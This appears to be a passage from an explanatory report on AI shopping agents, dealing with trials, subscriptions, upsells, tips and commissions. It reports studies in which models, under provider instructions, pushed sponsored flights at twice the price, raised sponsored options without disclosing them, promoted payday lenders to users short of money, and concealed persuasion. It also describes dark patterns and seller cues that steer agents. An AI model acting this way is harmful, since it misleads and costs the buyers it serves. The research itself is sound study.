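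The researchers estimate that 83% to 92% of inert readers foresaw their inertia and took the trial only if it was worth the risk. An agent that accepts trials for such people removes their main protection, which is not signing up.

The Lisbon buyer may be less careful than the newspaper's readers. People stop to think about a paywall because it presents one offer and asks for a card number. They give much less thought to a pre-ticked membership listed beside a seat and a donation, and if an agent does the booking, the buyer never sees the page.

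### A trial that saves €15

The best argument for accepting a trial is that an agent can take the discount and then cancel on time, which many people fail to do. Suppose the airline took €15 off the fare for anyone who started the membership trial. If *q* is the chance that nobody cancels before the first charge, the buyer's average gain is:

15 − 59.99 × *q*

The buyer breaks even when *q* is 25%. An agent that failed once in 20 trials would save its buyers €12 on average, and one that failed half the time would lose them €15. The membership in the actual Lisbon booking comes with no discount, so accepting it can only lose the buyer money unless they have a use for it.

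The break-even point falls to 12.5% if the buyer would overlook the charge two years in a row, and to 22% if the agent has to interrupt the buyer for a password, at a cost of €2. The UK plans to introduce a right to a refund after a trial becomes a paid subscription. This would raise the break-even point to 50% if half of the buyers who were charged noticed in time and got their money back.

If we leave out members who want to stay and assume that membership costs the airline nothing to provide, a €15 discount pays for itself only if more than a quarter of the people who take it fail to cancel. If agents failed to cancel much less often than that, the airline would probably shrink the discount or refuse it to agents. The saving is therefore likely to last only while most customers still shop for themselves.

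An agent can avoid most of the risk by cancelling straight after the purchase. At the newspaper, readers who cancelled kept their access until the end of the billing period, and many trials work this way. The agent then doesn't have to remember to cancel later, and if the first attempt fails, it has 30 days to try again. It must read the terms first, because some sellers end the trial or take back the discount as soon as the buyer cancels.

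Even so, the agent should ask before it starts the trial. Many sellers allow each customer only one trial, and the buyer might prefer to save it for a summer with several flights. The buyer may also not want an account with the airline, or feel uncomfortable joining something only to leave it. The agent is already writing to the buyer about the flexible fare, so it can add: "The fare is €15 less if I start a 30-day membership trial. I would cancel it today. If the cancellation failed, you would be charged €59.99 in a month."

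### Will the agent remember to cancel?

If the trial has to stay open, the agent must remember to cancel it weeks later, while doing other work. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this kind of memory in eight models, using eight set-ups. Over a simulated week of 80 steps, agents carried on with everyday activities and had to perform 81 delayed tasks, such as taking medicine at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. The scoring penalised both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time.

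GPT-5.4 did best, with 79.1% in its strongest set-up. But tasks that carried over from one day to another were much harder, and the models on average completed no more than half of them in any set-up. There were only seven such tasks, so this figure is rough. Agents did worst when they had to check somewhere, such as an inbox, to find the cue. An agent could therefore miss the seller's reminder about a trial, which usually arrives by email.

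Better memory software helps. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Pro-Memory, which keeps a list of unfinished intentions and checks new events against it. The table shows what Pro-Memory's results on the same simulated week would mean for the €15 trial if an agent forgot to cancel as often as it missed tasks in the test.

| Agent | Missed tasks | Average result of taking the trial |
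|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no added memory | 57% | €19.07 loss |
| GPT-4o with Pro-Memory | 37% | €7.22 loss |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Pro-Memory | 32% | €4.26 loss |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Pro-Memory | 25% | €0.19 gain |

These figures probably understate how well agents would cancel trials. Newer models have replaced all of those in the table, and the test requires action at a particular moment, while an agent can cancel a trial on any of 30 days. Instead of relying on a language model's memory, a provider can also use ordinary calendar software to start the agent a week before the deadline and again every day until the trial is cancelled.

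A calendar entry stays in place even if the buyer changes their mind, though. In one of Bei and colleagues' examples, a user planned a call to an insurance desk and later dropped the plan. Pro-Memory removed the call from its list, but one of the older memory systems proposed it again. An agent with the same fault could cancel a membership the buyer had decided to keep.

The agent also has to check that the cancellation worked. Pro-Memory crosses off a one-time task once the agent has acted, but Bei and colleagues point out that acting on a task doesn't always complete it. For a trial, the agent should keep the task open until the seller confirms the cancellation and the first billing date passes without a charge.

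### Can it get through the cancellation process?

Cancelling a subscription usually takes more work than starting one. For *Staying at the Roach Motel* (2023), researchers tried to cancel 67 news subscriptions and managed to cancel 63 of them online. On American sites visited from the United States, subscribing took an average of 3.5 clicks and cancelling took 5.8. An agent can easily handle the extra clicks, but it may be unable to cancel by phone or letter.

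The evidence on agents is mixed. Tang and colleagues tested a membership that users could cancel only by going through extra screens and entering a password. At least five of the six agents managed to cancel, as did everyone who tried without an agent. In the tests by Cuvin and colleagues, obstruction was the most effective kind of dark pattern, working on agents 89% to 97% of the time. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues told their agents to cancel, so the task itself required getting past the obstacles.

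Those agents also had the password. A real agent may not have one if it signed up through a guest checkout, or the seller may send a security code to the buyer's phone. Before accepting any trial, the agent should find the cancellation page and check that it can log in. If it later cannot cancel, it should tell the buyer several days before the charge and include a direct link to the cancellation page.

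### Subscriptions the buyer may want

Sometimes the buyer has asked for the subscription. If the message is "Get me this streaming service", the agent should subscribe, but the length of the commitment is still an incidental decision. The cheapest monthly plan is sensible because it is the easiest to leave. If the service costs €10 a month or €96 a year, though, the annual plan is cheaper from the tenth month, so the agent should mention it. If the buyer wants the service "for the World Cup", the agent should also turn off renewal on the first day.

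Shops often offer a discount on the first order to customers who sign up for repeat deliveries. Suppose the buyer wants a €20 bag of coffee, and the shop takes 10% off if they subscribe to monthly deliveries. Accepting saves €2 today but risks an €18 charge next month. If the buyer wouldn't use a second bag, accepting loses money on average when the chance of failing to cancel is above 11%. If the buyer would get €15 of value from that bag, an unwanted delivery costs only €3, and the break-even chance rises to 67%. The agent should decline the subscription on a first-time purchase, but ask a buyer who has ordered the same coffee several times whether they want it.

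An agent should not accept a subscription on its own even when it is for physical goods, because the buyer's first reminder may be a parcel they have already paid for. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) argues against requiring reminders for short-term deliveries such as meal kits, because people rarely forget a subscription that keeps arriving at the door. It is probably right that physical goods are less risky than cloud storage.

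An advertised price can also require a membership. Suppose another airline lists a fare at "€134 for members", charges everyone else €149 and offers no trial. If the buyer isn't a member, the agent should compare other airlines' fares with €149, or with €193.99 including the membership fee, because the buyer can't get the €134 fare without joining. It should buy at the non-member price if that is the best deal. This could cost a frequent flyer money, since four bookings a year with a €15 discount would just cover the fee. The agent can't tell from one errand how often the buyer will fly, so it should report the member price and let the buyer decide about future trips. If the seller sells only to members, the agent has to ask before joining.

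Renewals of services that the buyer already has need the opposite default. Agents can now find and cancel unused subscriptions, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026). But an agent that cancelled everything the buyer rarely opened would also cancel cloud backup and home insurance. Busch and colleagues similarly warn that if laws required people to actively accept each renewal, a customer who overlooked the message could lose an important contract. They see less danger in requiring active acceptance when a free trial ends.

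The agent should therefore write to the buyer before the renewal date, give the new price and the date the buyer last used the service, and leave the contract running if there is no reply. The seller would still profit when buyers don't reply, but asking them occasionally could save them a lot of money. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose whether to renew every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue that sellers earn from inattention. An agent's message would achieve less, because the buyer can ignore it. A buyer who wants more help can give a standing instruction such as "Cancel any streaming service I haven't watched for two months", which would not affect the insurance.

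## Which upgrades and small charges can an agent settle itself?

An agent can accept an upgrade or a small charge without asking if at least one of these is true:

- the buyer's instruction requires it;
- the site forces a choice, and one option is plainly the cheapest that does the job;
- a standing instruction covers it.

Otherwise the agent should leave the extra out or ask, but it can safely accept an upgrade that costs nothing, now or later. If the airline sold its flexible fare for the same €134 as the basic one, the agent should take the flexible fare.

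### Bags, delivery, seats and currencies

The Lisbon buyer asked for a cabin bag, so the agent adds one. If the airline sells several sizes, the smallest that counts as a cabin bag fits a request for the cheapest flight. The agent should also check bundles, because a €155 fare that included a bag and a seat would cost less than the basic fare and bag at €158.

Delivery is the most common forced choice. Suppose a shop charges €4 for delivery in about five days and €9 for delivery tomorrow. The agent should normally pay €4, but if the buyer wants a present for Saturday and the slower parcel might come on Monday, the €9 delivery is the cheapest option that meets the buyer's need. Free collection from a shop 12 km away is harder to judge, because the agent may not know whether the buyer can get there.

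A passenger travelling alone can usually take the free seat the airline assigns, so the agent can remove an €11 seat reservation. For two passengers, it should ask whether they mind sitting apart. A standing instruction to book the buyer an aisle seat doesn't cover a companion's seat.

The €28 flexible fare meets none of the three conditions, so the agent should ask about it, as the earlier calculation suggested.

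Shops often substitute groceries hours after the order, when a packer finds an item out of stock, so the agent has to decide in advance whether to allow a substitute for each item. A request for plain pasta covers another brand at the same price, which is fine for most buyers. For gluten-free pasta, the agent should refuse any substitute the buyer hasn't specifically approved, because going without pasta is better than risking an allergic reaction.

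The agent also has to choose a currency. Paying in pounds would cost the Lisbon buyer the extra €6.32 worked out earlier. The buyer would know the exact amount in pounds straight away, but few people would pay €6.32 for that. The agent should therefore choose euros unless the card's own fee is higher than the airline's mark-up.

### How much would buyers let an agent do?

People disagree about where an agent should stop. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to judge 270 possible purchases of clothes and hotel rooms. Each person played a buyer with a given shopping history and price limit, then chose the furthest the agent could go: not buying, asking first or buying automatically. The researchers varied how much the agent knew about the product, whether the buyer could return it, how the price compared with the limit and whether there was time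 pressure.

The 15 participants' most common answer was "confirm first." The 16 AI models in the study often went further than the participants would have allowed, even when a product suited the buyer badly or the model had reported that important information was missing. However, the models had been told that the buyer didn't want to hear from them unless necessary, as many real buyers would say. The participants' answers are also only an approximate standard, because the participants were playing a role and two of them co-wrote the study.

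A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers better than any combination of model and instructions the researchers tried. But what it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels. Similarly, a buyer who lets an agent replace worn-out socks automatically has said very little about airline seats. The agent should therefore apply a standing instruction only to the kind of purchase it names.

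### Donations, carbon offsets and tips

The €2 donation on the Lisbon page passes none of the tests, and no price comparison can show that it is good value. But a standing instruction can make small donations practical. "Round up for the food bank, at most €50 a year" specifies the charity and sets a limit that the agent can track across shops. Without the yearly limit, €2 donations on 100 purchases would add up to €200.

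A carbon offset pays someone else to reduce or remove emissions. An agent can treat it like a donation, since the passenger gets the same flight either way and the checkout page rarely has enough information to judge the project. The buyer loses little if the agent declines, because they can read about offsets later and buy one elsewhere. If an employer's travel policy requires an offset, the agent can treat the policy as a standing instruction.

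Tips are harder because some workers rely on them. In the United States, federal law lets employers pay tipped staff as little as $2.13 an hour in cash wages if tips bring the total to at least $7.25. Many app-based delivery drivers also depend on tips for much of their income. An agent that tipped nothing by default would make that choice for every buyer who never changed the setting. If it placed 100,000 food orders a week and removed an average tip of $4 from each, drivers would lose $400,000 weekly.

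But a tip is still the buyer's money, and the platform chooses the suggested amount. A card reader may display a suggested tip of 20% for a bottle of water the customer took from the fridge. The tip may not raise the worker's pay either. Until 2019, the delivery company DoorDash counted tips towards the amount it had guaranteed its drivers, so a tip often reduced what the company itself paid.

I would treat custom as part of the buyer's likely intention here, but not as permission to choose an amount.

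The agent should ask the buyer how much to tip the first time they order from a service where people usually tip, and save the answer, such as "15% for food delivery, nothing at self-service counters." If the buyer doesn't reply, the agent can order without a tip and send a reminder, since many delivery apps accept tips afterwards. It should send the reminder promptly, because the driver has already done the work.

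### Credit, store cards and marketing

An agent should not sign the buyer up for instalments, even interest-free ones, because it can't see the buyer's other debts. A store card involves more than instalments do, because the buyer may have to state their income and the application may leave a mark on their credit record. If a shop offers 15% off a €400 washing machine for opening a store card, the €60 saving is worth mentioning if the agent is already writing to the buyer, but the buyer should fill in the application.

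The agent has to read each marketing consent box and pick the answer that shares the least data, because leaving a box empty doesn't always refuse the emails. In the EU and the UK, a shop may email its own customers about similar products if it gave them a chance to object when it took their address. The box may therefore read "Tick here if you do not want our offers", in which case leaving it empty allows the emails. The agent should also decline to save the card, because a stored card makes it easier for the seller to collect a later charge, such as a membership fee.

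### Do agents pick the right option?

Models sometimes fail to find the cheapest adequate option even when the prices are in plain view. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the positions and randomly changed prices, ratings and labels to measure how much each affected the agent's choice.

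In a simpler test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. In the main experiment, the researchers estimated that a product Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be picked about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped.

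Labels also affected how often agents picked a product. The table shows how often an agent would pick a product with each label if it would pick that product 10% of the time without a label. The last column shows how much the seller could raise the price of an "Overall Pick" without losing sales.

| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" | Price rise the "Overall Pick" label offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
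| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 138% |

The agents were slightly less likely to choose advertised products but more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. An airline may benefit similarly from labeling its flexible fare "Most popular", although the experiment compared products, not upgrades. The position and label effects also appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so ordering through a protocol would not remove them.

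In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), customers' agents exchanged messages with agents for restaurants and building contractors, then accepted an offer and paid. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

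If an airline's system replied with the flexible fare first, an agent like these might accept it before the basic fare arrived. Collecting all the options before choosing prevents this. Ordinary code can then find the lowest total that meets the buyer's requirements, whatever order the options are listed in.

The way a shop presents products still affects what newer models buy. In tests by Li and colleagues, five families of models bought the best product 78.6% of the time in neutral shops and 17.3% of the time when the shops used all eight kinds of steering. In one experiment, the researchers moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the page. Before the move, the agent looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, it bought the product in 48 of 60. Allouah and colleagues found a small penalty for the word "Sponsored", which is consistent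 with this result because they measured the label separately from the better position that advertisers pay for.

Li and colleagues also tested a trick that applies to upgrades. The search page showed the price of a basic configuration, and only the product page showed the price of the version the buyer needed. A mid-sized version of GPT-5.6 bought the misleadingly priced product in 35 of 60 runs. An agent buying a laptop with a larger drive should therefore compare prices that include that drive.

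A seller's wording can lead a model to choose a more expensive product over an equivalent one. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two equivalent products and added a sentence such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With several of the sentences, models chose the product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a €134 fare, that is between about €2 and €29. The flexible fare costs €28 more, so a strong enough sentence could affect whether an agent chooses it, though the study tested mostly older models.

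Agents can also spend too little. In a case from *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), the buyer set a limit of $140 and told the agent to put quality first among the products that qualified. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a $91 product with a quality score of 82 instead of a $108 product that scored 96. Choosing the cheapest option is right for the Lisbon flight because the buyer asked for it, but an agent should not do the same for a buyer who asked for something else.

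Even imperfect agents may improve on a platform's default. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared the sellers that models chose on Amazon with those that Amazon selects automatically. The models gave more weight to ratings and price, while Amazon's selection heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped.

### What changes when the provider earns from the upgrade?

The agent's provider, like the shop, may earn more from an expensive option. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The site's instructions encouraged but did not order each model to favour airlines that paid a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at roughly half the price.

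Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. An agent that can read its user's email can often infer which group the user is in.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that paid no commission. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time, usually without disclosing the sponsorship. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so fact-checking the agent's message would not have exposed the problem.

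These results seem to conflict with the mock-shop experiment, where models penalized sponsored products. The difference is probably that the "sponsored" label was part of a shop's page, while the airlines' names were in instructions from the company running the assistant. Models learn to follow those instructions, so the company's own incentives may be a bigger danger to the buyer than a seller's advertising.

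Better instructions help some models. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight test with ten openly available models and two from OpenAI. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for OpenAI's. Asking a model to put the customer first is less reliable. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even after that instruction.

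The results for credit were much worse. Maier, Sopa and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then had a user describe money problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. A provider that earns commission on instalment plans should not let the model decide when to mention them.

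Even a small commission can change a close decision. In the earlier calculation, accepting the flexible fare on a guess left the average buyer 80 cents worse off than declining it. If the agent treated its provider's income as a benefit, a 3% commission on the €28 upgrade, or 84 cents, would reverse the decision whenever the agent couldn't reach the buyer. A flat fee for each completed order would remove this incentive, because the provider would earn the same with or without the upgrade.

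### The dispute over upselling in Google's protocol

Upselling means offering a customer a more expensive version of what they came to buy. It became a subject of public argument when Google announced its Universal Commerce Protocol on 11 January 2026. Lindsay Owens, who runs the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, objected to "cross-sell and upsell modules" in the protocol's published plans, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Mode Checkout Can't Raise Prices*. PPC Land's *Google's shopping AI sparks surveillance pricing debate* reports that Owens described a system of "personalized upselling" that would analyse people's chats to overcharge them. US senator Elizabeth Warren took up the criticism.

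Google called the claims about pricing inaccurate. In posts quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: We Prohibit Showing Different Prices In Search/AI Mode vs Website*, it said it bans shops from showing higher prices on Google than on their own sites. It said that upselling means showing premium options, with the choice "always with the user", and that its Direct Offers trial can only lower prices or add benefits such as free shipping. Google also told TechCrunch that its Business Agent cannot use an individual's data to change a shop's prices, according to Storyboard18's *Google's AI shopping push sparks consumer backlash over fears of 'surveillance pricing'* (2026).

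This answers the most serious version of the accusation, that Google's checkout would quietly raise the price of the same item. It doesn't settle whether a shop could use a conversation to decide who sees which upgrade. Offering the €28 flexible fare to someone who mentioned uncertain plans could be helpful, but showing it first to anyone who seems rich would be closer to what Owens fears, even if every buyer paid the same €28.

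Sellers can also use discounts to charge customers different prices based on what they will pay. If an airline raised its fare to €150 and gave €16 off only to people who hesitated, everyone else would pay €16 more than they do now, even though each individual offer would only lower the price. Google's rule would allow this as long as the €150 fare also appeared on the airline's site.

"The choice is always with the user" is true only if the user makes the choice. When an agent can buy alone, the upsell is offered to the agent, and the buyer may never see it. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, published in October 2026, warns that agents are well suited to surveillance pricing, where a seller uses personal data to set a price, because they get more data, trust and access with less responsibility.

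### What can disclosure fix?

Telling buyers about a commission, the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, may do little to change what they choose. In two experiments reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an eBook through either an ordinary search engine or a conversation with an AI model. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the model tried to persuade people to take a sponsored book, 61.2% did, compared with 22.4% of those who used the search engine. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers instructed the model to hide its intentions, fewer than one person in ten noticed the promotion.

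It is less clear that these people ended up worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that when participants could keep their book or take $1, the persuaded group did not value their books significantly less. A free eBook is also a mild test, because choosing a sponsored one cost nothing extra, unlike choosing a sponsored flight at twice the price.

Disclosure can't protect a buyer whose agent accepts the upgrade without asking, since the notice arrives after the payment. It also doesn't address how an agent's questions can influence the buyer. A provider that earns commission on flexible fares could program its agent to ask every buyer about changing plans and never mention that the airline allows a free change within 24 hours. Each question would be honest, and the terms of service might disclose the commission, but the buyer would hear only about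 the option that earns the provider money.

Disclosure is more useful before the buyer has delegated anything. A buyer who knows that one provider charges a flat fee and another takes a share of each upgrade can choose between them, and researchers can check whether the second provider's agent accepts more upgrades. At the checkout, the notice should also show the option that the commission might have led the agent to leave out: "€158 with the basic fare, €186 with the flexible fare. We earn €1.40 more if you choose the flexible fare." The buyer can then decide whether the flexible fare is worth another €28, whatever they think of the commission.
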